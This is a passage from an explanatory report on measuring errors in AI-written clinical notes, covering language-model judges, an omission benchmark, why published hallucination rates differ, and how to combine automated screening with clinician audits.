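where *ρ* is the rank correlation between them. Unrelated ratings therefore score 0.5, not 0. The study seems to compare two sets at a time, the judge's and the radiologists', so on this reading most of the judges did no better than chance. They may have done somewhat better than that, because yes-or-no labels produce many ties, and ties lower *W* unless the calculation corrects for them. The highest *W* for a summary's relevance was 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

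The judges missed some hallucinations and flagged some accurate statements. One passed a summary that added "He abuses alcohol" to a smoker's history. Another wrongly reported that the record contained no chest X-ray from 4 April 2025. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to search for hallucinations. Their judges were fairly small, compressed models running on two consumer graphics cards, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

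*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 235 billion parameters as judges on German hospital texts. In one task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The best configuration found 90% of the errors that experts had rated major or critical, and the worst found 13%.

The configuration that reached 90% also raised many false alarms. It had the lowest agreement with the experts of any tested, with an AC1 of 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84. A hospital that chose its judge by agreement alone would have rejected the one that caught the most serious errors.

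When Pakull and colleagues had judges score summaries instead, the best-aligned judge rated the accuracy of report summaries an average of 0.66 points too high on a five-point scale. Overrating is worrying because a reader may check a summary less carefully if it has a high accuracy score.

### A benchmark for omissions

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes in August 2026 to test whether judges can detect omissions. Each pair has a note that the team corrected against the consultation transcript and a copy of that note with one error. The main test used 495 pairs. The copy lacks a fact in 293 of them and contains an added or altered fact in the other 202.

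Removing a fact completely from a note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three two-way choices. The judge either checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also checks whether the note is complete. It either answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

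The paired score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the clean one, counting each tie as half. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge design | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, yes/no, once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support, yes/no, eight times | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
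| Support, 0–10, once | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support, 0–10, eight times | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, 0–10, once | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, 0–10, eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

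The design in the last row rated the incomplete note lower in 43% of pairs, gave both notes the same score in 41%, and rated the incomplete note higher in 16%. Because of these ties, a paired score isn't the share of pairs the judge got right.

The last two columns matter more to a hospital because it never has a clean copy for comparison. Asking a yes-or-no question about completeness raised recall to about 40%, but the judge also flagged about a third of the clean notes. The other designs flagged notes with omissions hardly more often than clean ones.

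These judges ran on low-cost settings that allowed no reasoning before the answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the prompt from the second-to-last row, did better, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean notes. Like the other judges, it did worse on omissions, with a paired score of 68%, compared with 96% for added or altered facts.

People miss omissions too, but apparently no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. The task was different, so this is only a rough comparison.

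### Why an open question fails

A judge can check for fabrications by searching the transcript for support for each statement in the note. It can't find omissions this way because the missing information isn't in the note. To find important omissions, the judge would first have to work out what the note should contain, and a prompt for a single verdict doesn't require that step.

Fox and colleagues connect this with AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited one. The models found insertions easily but were far worse at finding deletions. The proposed explanation is that a language model's attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost performance, but doing this in a clinical note would require already knowing what is missing.

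Changing how the judges were prompted helped little. The prompt for the team's own commercial judge included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line slightly lowered recall, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised recall to 25.6%, with false alarms still at 12.1%. Letting the basic judge reason at length raised its paired score for omissions from 57% to 67% on a smaller set of pairs, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained.

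### Checking facts one by one

Two methods did better by turning the open question into a list of closed ones. The first is a pipeline of several model calls. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how much each remaining one matters, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. For example, if the patient said she was allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic, the question becomes "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

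Grolleau and colleagues use a similar check to evaluate discharge summaries, but clinicians choose the key facts. This takes expert time for each patient, which the pipeline avoids.

The list of facts alone explains only about a quarter of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score for omissions rose from 57% to 63%. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

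How the pipeline combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. A consultation yields about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the share that the note covers. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The pipeline instead flags a note if any fact graded critical is absent. On the smaller set of pairs, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a threshold on the share of facts covered caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

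The second method is a single prompt written by an optimizer, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The best-scoring prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It works only if the model is allowed to reason before scoring. The judge scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
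|---|---|---|
| Recall, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Recall, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |

The single prompt's recall and false-alarm rate come from a majority vote over three runs, so that level of performance probably costs about three times the listed price.

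Suppose 100 notes out of 1,000 each lack one important fact. The pipeline would flag about 25 of them and miss about 75, and it would also flag 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 37 and miss 63, and it would also flag 56 complete notes. A clinician could check the pipeline's flags quickly, because each includes the fact to look for. To check a flag from the single prompt, the clinician would have to compare the whole note with the transcript.

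The pipeline also detects fabrications poorly, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. Its paired score for added or altered facts was 66%, lower than every design in the earlier table, while the single prompt scored 98%. A hospital using the pipeline would therefore need a second judge to catch these errors.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline. A physician on their team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This supports the pipeline, but the sample is small and the reviewer was not independent.

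### Results on real notes

The team also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, taken from a companion study. That study had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no error in the other 174.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
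| Best ordinary judge, original threshold | 29.9% | 9.8% |

The two methods flagged far more notes of both kinds than they did in the benchmark. Each flawed benchmark note lacks one chosen fact, while real notes lack many. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be genuine omissions that the companion study didn't find.

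With a new threshold, the single prompt still did better than the ordinary judge. The 32.2% is probably optimistic, because the team seems to have chosen and tested the threshold on the same notes. A hospital would need notes that someone had already checked to set its own threshold, so the method still requires some annotation.

The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it identified the fact that the companion study had found missing. The count of 34 is approximate because it comes from an automatic comparison of wording.

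### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method catches an omission when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the allergy section might leave out a penicillin allergy that the treatment plan mentions as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. The benchmark has 57 such pairs. The pipeline flagged none of the incomplete notes, and the single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about the same as its false-alarm rate.

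Whether these are failures is debatable, since the information is still in the note. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A clinician who looked only at the allergy section would miss it. But in 37 of the 61, the fact was still in the assessment or plan, which many clinicians read first, so these omissions are probably less dangerous than complete ones. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

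### Grading severity

The pipeline's rule depends on its severity grades, but two language models that graded severity without written criteria agreed poorly (κ = 0.18). They disagreed mostly in one direction. Of the 52 details that one model graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical".

The team then wrote a rubric, which applies these tests in order:

1. If the error could plausibly change what a clinician does next, it is critical.
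2. If it removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning or advice on when to seek help, it is also critical.
3. If it only weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A grader who is torn between two grades chooses the lower one.

With the rubric, κ was 0.66, but the two comparisons also differed in their graders and in how many details were graded. The first pair of graders were successive versions of one company's model and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different companies and graded 683. In a further test with the rubric that was closer to the original comparison, κ was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rubric therefore seems to improve agreement considerably, though by less than the difference between the first two κ values.

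Models can agree with each other and still grade incorrectly. The rubric made both models grade more severely, and one rated 64% of details critical, up from 51%. When the team's physician regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule, the physician judged only one critical at first, but six after reviewing the context. All ten were clinically relevant, but a hospital that defined "critical" more narrowly would get fewer flags.

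Detailed instructions don't always help a judge match clinicians. Pakull and colleagues found that adding explicit rules for each quality criterion made all the models' scores less accurate, while adding examples helped most of them. In the radiology study, describing every point on the rating scale generally worked no better than describing only the two ends.

### Judges that share the writer's blind spots

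A judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. In VeriFact's test, for example, one Llama model both wrote the summaries and judged them. Suppose 5% of a model's statements are wrong. If the judge's weaknesses are unrelated to the model's and it catches 80% of the errors, one statement in 100 is an undetected error. If the judge is instead prone to half of the same errors, misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% overall, and three statements in 100 are undetected errors.

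Studies have mostly tested whether language-model judges favour their own writing. Croxford and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-4o, which gave its own summaries lower scores than another judge did. This doesn't show whether GPT-4o catches its own factual errors, because a model can give its own style low scores and still miss them.

Pakull and colleagues found a broader preference for machine-written text. They showed judges pairs of discharge summaries for the same patient, one written by a clinician and one by a Qwen model. Experts chose the clinician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the best-aligned judge chose it in 66.3%. All six judges favoured the machine-written text more than the experts did, and some favoured it more than the Qwen model that had written it. Pakull and colleagues attribute this to stylistic features that language models share. If so, using a judge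 from a different company won't remove the bias, and comparisons scored by a judge will tend to overrate AI notes relative to clinicians' notes.

The omission benchmark could miss some kinds of facts, because the model that lists facts for the pipeline also helped write the answer key. Any kind of fact that this model consistently overlooks will be missing from both. A simpler checker that used a different model to list the facts did about as well as the pipeline, which suggests that the pipeline's advantage doesn't come from matching the key, but the key could still be incomplete.

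Adding more judges has not solved the problem so far. A group of o3-mini judges that discussed their scores had an ICC of 0.77 with the physicians, lower than that of a single o3-mini judge. In one case, a judge prompted to score generously and another prompted to score strictly both gave a summary 5 for organization, so the group settled on 5, while the physicians' median score was 3.

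## Why do published error rates for deployed tools differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some tools make more errors than others, but researchers also count different units, define errors differently and review more or less strictly. The strictness of the review alone can change a rate severalfold.

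### Four published rates

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors use a platform called CREOLA to annotate 12,999 sentences from machine-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. All seven authors are affiliated with Tortus AI, a London vendor.

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues reports a much higher rate for a summarizer built into Epic's record software. The preprint covers 706 summaries from a seven-hospital system. In 671 of them, an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the atomic units, or single facts, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

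Suki, which sells an AI scribe, compared the scribe's notes with physicians' notes for the same 97 visits. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

The most detailed count of errors comes from the team that built the omission benchmark. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found at least one verified error in 31.3% of notes from three commercial scribes.

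| Study | Rate | Unit | What counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentence | Hallucinations | 50 doctors |
| Mount Sinai preprint, as reported by Yesil Science | 11.79% | Atomic unit | Hallucinations | Automated detector |
| Palm and colleagues | 31% | Note | Any inaccuracy due to hallucinated content | Two blinded reviewers per note |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Note | Any important error, including omissions | Panel of language models |

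The 31% and the 31.3% are nearly equal by coincidence. The reviewers in Palm and colleagues' study answered one yes-or-no question about hallucinated content, while the census also counts omissions and text under the wrong heading.

### From sentences to notes

A small error rate per sentence becomes a much larger one per note, because one bad sentence is enough to make a note count. If each sentence has a probability *q* of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, the probability that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

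1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

At Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853³⁰) of containing at least one hallucinated sentence, assuming hallucinations occur independently. The chance is 14% for a 10-sentence note and 59% for a 60-sentence note.

The error rate also depends on how severe a hallucination must be to count. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations were significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. That is 0.65% of sentences, or about an 18% chance of at least one significant hallucination in a 30-sentence note. The doctors' annotations covered 18 experimental configurations, so the 1.47% is an average across them, not the rate of one finished product.

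Errors are not really independent, since a poor recording, for example, may cause several in one note. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note contains 0.44 hallucinations on average, however they are distributed. If every affected note had two, only 22% of notes would be affected, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent.

The census gives some idea of how much errors cluster. By the team's lowest estimate, the 565 notes contained about 265 distinct errors. If these had been scattered at random, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, not far above the 31.3% that actually did. The team's other estimates are higher and imply more clustering.

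By the same arithmetic, a 12% error rate per unit can be worse than a 31% rate per note. The Epic summaries averaged about 60 atomic units, so the detector flagged about seven per summary. Unless the flags were heavily concentrated in a few summaries, nearly every summary had at least one. In the census, more than two-thirds of notes had no verified error.

Omissions need a different denominator, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors found that 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts contained something the note left out. At that rate, a consultation with 150 sentences would have about five such sentences, even if the note were only 30 sentences long.

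### How far to trust the counts

The detector in the Mount Sinai preprint agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. Assuming disagreements were equally common in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9% if they were all false alarms and about 15% if they were all missed errors. The 295 units came from only five summaries, so the real uncertainty is wider than this range.

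Yesil Science also reports that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a summary based on a few of them isn't necessarily poor, but the 11.79% doesn't include anything the tool missed in the rest. When researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so a clinician who checks one summary can't assume that the next version will be equally accurate.

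Palm and colleagues compared the AI's notes with notes written by physicians. The physicians had not met the patients and worked from the recordings and transcripts, so they had the same information as the AI. Reviewers still found hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes. Perhaps the physicians added things nobody had mentioned, or perhaps the reviewers counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. In either case, the gap of 11 percentage points is a better measure of the risk added by the AI than its 31% rate.

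One physician wrote all the reference notes for each specialty, so an unusually careful or careless author could have affected the size of that gap. The researchers also excluded any recording that could identify the patient, and only 126 of 930 visits met their criteria. Reviewers preferred the AI notes in 47% of comparisons and the physicians' notes in 39%, despite the hallucinations in the AI notes.

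### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes, labelled A, B and C. The set comprised 57 recorded UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote. Scribe A wrote two notes for nearly every consultation, so there were 565 notes in total.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute them if they reasonably could. Both rejected 4,663 candidates and both upheld 423. They disagreed on the other 812, and a third model upheld 195 of those. That left 618 findings in 177 notes, or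 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The table shows the six largest groups of findings. Different searches often found the same error, so the totals are higher than the number of distinct errors.

| Error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
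| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has no diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | The note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination |
| Plan recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that staff still had to arrange appears as completed |

A detector that looks for supporting text would have trouble catching some of these errors. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, and two of the scribes recorded that the splint had been applied. The transcript mentions a thumb splint, so a detector that retrieved only that line could mark the claim as supported.

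None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the patient's name, sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate in a hospital may still differ somewhat, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and might prevent others. A scribe could also copy outdated information from the record.

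The choice of consultations affected the rate even more. The scribes made verified errors in 43.4% of notes from the UK recordings, 28.3% from the US visits and about 17% from the team's own scenarios. Combining the three sets in different proportions would have changed the overall rate.

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which has a commercial interest in persuading buyers that evaluation matters. They didn't test any Composo product, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they withheld the notes and the scribes' names, so outsiders can't check the figures for each scribe.

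### The clinicians' blind checks

A physician on the team reviewed 21 of the verified findings, mixed with nine candidates that the panel had rejected, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. An independent clinician did the same with 12 other findings and four rejected candidates, and upheld all 12. These results are decent evidence that most of the 618 findings are real errors, although the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of verified findings upheld are 77% to 99% and 76% to 100%, respectively.

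But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors, and accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw overall. Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error, so near-unanimous acceptance could mean that they tend to agree with whatever someone has already flagged. It could also mean that the panel was much stricter than a clinician would be. The 13 were probably more convincing than most rejected candidates, because the team had drawn them from those the panel considered important.

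### One change of instruction

To measure how much the count depends on the reviewer's standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors. They changed the instruction but kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

Under the original, strict instruction, the model must reject a candidate error if it could be a paraphrase, a justified inference, a normal convention or clinically immaterial, or if the model is in doubt. Under the lenient instruction, the model must judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it enters the record, even if the error is minor or arguable.

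| Reviewer | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 raised it by only one percentage point. A vendor could truthfully report that 28% or 97% of these notes contain an error, depending on the instruction it chose.

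The two instructions differ in how they define an error as well as in strictness, since one excludes immaterial errors and the other includes minor ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of telling the model to reject doubtful cases, but the definition seems to matter a great deal. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose from 4.3% under the panel to 88.5% under the lenient instruction. There is usually little doubt about which heading a sentence is under, only about whether the error matters.

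The 79.0% may also be high because Claude Opus 5 was reviewing candidates it had proposed itself. But it was harsher than GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction, so Fox and colleagues think a lenient GPT-5.5 would uphold even more candidates. Neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. The clinicians accepted all 13 rejected candidates, which suggests that the strict figure is lower than many clinicians would give.

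Other teams have found similar effects. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026) in which the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. In another vendor study (Bergman and colleagues, 2026), an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians flagged them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict.

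The review standard also affects which errors appear most common. Omissions were 23.1% of the verified findings in the census, but 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier studies with human reviewers. The panel upheld 24.6% of candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Language-model judges are also weak at finding omissions, so the low share is not evidence that these scribes rarely leave things out.

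### The Texas settlement

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records and drafts notes in hospitals. The agreement was the first of its kind for generative AI in healthcare, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024).

Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. The attorney general's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive.

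The settlement didn't establish the real hallucination rate, and the company paid no penalty. Holland & Knight (2024) explain that the company must make clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics. The settlement's terms last five years, and Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that buyers of AI products can use them to prepare questions for vendors.

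A severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 is very expensive to demonstrate. If reviewers check *n* items and find no severe hallucination, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would have to check about 300,000 items without finding one. If each item is a single statement that takes 2.4 minutes to check, as in VeriFact-BHC, the work would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at $100 an hour. If each item is a whole summary that takes 12 minutes, it would take 60,000 hours and cost $6 million.

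An automated detector could check 300,000 items cheaply, but a detector that misses most severe errors will also produce a very low error rate, so the vendor would first have to show how many such errors it catches. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". By the figures above, about 650 in every 100,000 sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study contained a significant hallucination. That study tested a different product, and "significant" may cover much more than "severe", so the gap doesn't show that Pieces was wrong. But it does give a hospital a reason to ask how "severe" was defined.

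### Before comparing two rates

NHS England requires organizations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. As Fox and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how to calculate that rate, so two suppliers could comply and still give figures that aren't comparable.

A buyer or regulator should therefore ask what the rate is a percentage of, and how long the average note is. Units can differ even more than in the studies above. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) reports that nine of 20 scribes approved by Ontario fabricated information in a test. That 45% is a share of products and doesn't measure how often any of them fabricated information.

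The supplier should also disclose which errors it leaves out of its count. One supplier reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical. The exact instructions given to reviewers, whether people or models, matter too because they also affect which errors are counted.

Error rates also depend on which notes were reviewed and who chose them. In a pilot at UC Davis Health, physicians reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes they had written with an AI scribe and reported 41 hallucinations, according to SmarterArticles. That is about one hallucination for every nine notes reviewed. If busy physicians skipped the longest or most complicated notes, the rate for all 7,545 could be higher. To interpret any published rate, a buyer also needs to know whether the tool had access to the patient's record and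 which version produced the notes.

Even complete answers may show only that two rates aren't comparable. The better test is to run both products on the same consultations, preferably the buyer's own, and review all the notes the same way. Including some notes written by clinicians would show how many errors the same reviewers find in ordinary documentation.

Such a test needs a fairly large sample. For the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed again, the panel's 27.8% had a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between products with error rates of 20% and 30%, a hospital would need roughly 300 notes from each product, assuming the notes are independent. Model calls in the census cost about $530, or 94 cents per note, so reviewing 600 notes would cost about $560. Producing the notes takes longer, because a scribe that listens to audio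 has to hear each consultation in real time.

The ranking of scribes can also change between a strict and a lenient review instruction, so it is worth reviewing a sample under both. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe in the census as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places. Scribe A had the lowest share both times, but it received transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so its lower share may not mean it is the better product.

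## How can automated screening and expert review be combined?

A hospital can screen notes with a detector to choose which ones clinicians read, and have clinicians audit a random sample to measure what the detector misses. A developer can also have clinicians write scoring criteria once, then have a model apply them to every new version of a product. Only screening can catch an error in a particular patient's note before it does harm.

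### Reading only the flagged notes

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes and 5% of them contain an error. A detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a clinician takes ten minutes to check a note. These figures are all assumptions.

The detector flags 400 of the 500 flawed notes and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Clinicians read these 1,350 notes, which takes 225 hours instead of the 1,667 needed to read all 10,000. No clinician reads the other 100 flawed notes.

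The next table changes the share of flawed notes and the recall, but keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Flawed notes | Recall | Notes flagged | Flawed notes missed | Hours of review | Minutes per flawed note found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1,350 | 100 | 225 | 34 |
| 1% | 80% | 1,070 | 20 | 178 | 134 |
| 30% | 80% | 3,100 | 600 | 517 | 13 |
| 5% | 50% | 1,200 | 250 | 200 | 48 |
| 5% | 25% | 1,075 | 375 | 179 | 86 |

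Most flags are false alarms, so review hours barely fall when the detector's recall drops. A hospital that monitored only review hours would hardly notice that its detector had stopped finding errors.

Screening is worthwhile only if it saves more money than the missed errors cost. In the first row, it saves 1,442 hours and misses 100 flawed notes. At $100 an hour, that is a saving of about $1,440 per missed note, so the average missed note must do less than $1,440 of harm. When 30% of notes are flawed, the saving falls to about $190 per missed note. That row may be more realistic, since the census of three commercial scribes found an important error in 31.3% of notes.

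Screening is pointless when recall is no higher than the false-alarm rate, because a random selection of notes would do as well. Some detectors do little better than that. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested for omissions flagged about 40% of incomplete notes and 32% of clean ones. In the example, it would send clinicians about 3,220 notes containing about 200 of the 500 flawed ones, while a random 3,220 would contain 161. The team's best single prompt, with a recall of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, would flag about 770 notes and miss 315 of the flawed ones.

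### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags a statement. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to set that threshold from a chosen limit on missed errors. For hallucinations, it uses a method called conformal risk control.

1. GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of summaries as supported or unsupported by its source.
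2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores each sentence five times, and the system averages the scores.
3. For each possible threshold, the researchers count the summaries that would still contain an unflagged hallucination.
4. They choose the threshold with the fewest flags for which (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit, where *m* is that count and *n* is the number of summaries.

With 350 summaries and a limit of 15%, at most 51 may contain an unflagged hallucination. The average risk will then stay within the limit if new summaries resemble the old ones.

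The system flagged 8% to 24% of sentences across five kinds of text and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had labelled. Roughly a fifth to a half of its flags were correct, as calculated from the published rates. It also flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that two clinicians identified in 46 documents.

The guarantee has weaknesses. On one hospital's discharge summaries, the system caught 95% of hallucinated sentences, but 12.8% of summaries still contained one that it hadn't flagged. When the researchers set the threshold on short summaries from that hospital and tested it on long ones, that share rose to 17.5%, above the guaranteed limit. The guarantee also relies on GPT-5's labels to determine what counts as an error. If GPT-5 and the cheaper model miss the same errors, more will get through than calculated.

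Screening for omissions saves clinicians much less reading. The system shows them source sentences that seem important and may be missing from the summary. In the discharge records, which averaged 358 sentences, it picked out 236, so clinicians would still have to read about two-thirds of the record.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate how many errors a detector misses, clinicians have to read some of the notes it didn't flag. Statisticians can then combine the clinicians' labels with the detector's output on all the remaining notes.

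Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for this. If *f* is the machine's verdict on a note (1 for flawed, 0 for sound) and *Y* is the clinician's, then

estimated error rate = average of *f* over the unlabelled notes + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the labelled sample.

The second term corrects the detector's bias. Suppose the hospital has 10,400 notes, and clinicians read 400 chosen at random. The detector flags 13.5% of the other 10,000. The 400 labelled notes divide as follows.

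| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician finds an error | 16 | 4 |
| Clinician finds no error | 38 | 342 |

The average difference between clinician and machine is (4 − 38) / 400, or −8.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 13.5% − 8.5% = 5%.

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*),

where *n* is the number of labelled notes and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Here that gives 5% ± 3.1 points. Surprisingly, the clinicians' 400 labels give a narrower interval by themselves, at ± 2.1 points. Errors are rare in this example and false alarms are common, so the detector adds more noise than information.

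A later version of the method avoids this problem by giving the machine's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimated error rate = clinicians' average + λ × (machine's average on unlabelled notes − machine's average on labelled notes).

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the machine is biased. The best weight in the example is about 0.27, which narrows the interval to ±1.9 points. The 400 labels then give the same precision as about 495 labels used alone, which saves clinicians 16 hours.

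More accurate detectors reduce the need for human labels further. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated a detector whose verdicts had a correlation of 0.9 with the human labels, twice the correlation in the example above. Adding 1,000 items scored only by the detector made an estimate based on 500 human labels about as precise as one based on 1,100 human labels alone.

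They also tested the method on 568 conversations with AI assistants, of which experts had labelled 52.5% as risky. A language-model judge labelled 65.5% as risky, 13 percentage points too high. With only 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone usually missed it. The test was not medical, but the correction works the same way for any yes-or-no label.

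### Why the sample must include unflagged notes

If clinicians audited only flagged notes, the average difference between their verdicts and the detector's would be about −70%, because seven flags in ten are false. The formula would then give an error rate of −57%, which is impossible. Counting only the confirmed flags would give an error rate of 4%, but that would leave out every error the detector missed.

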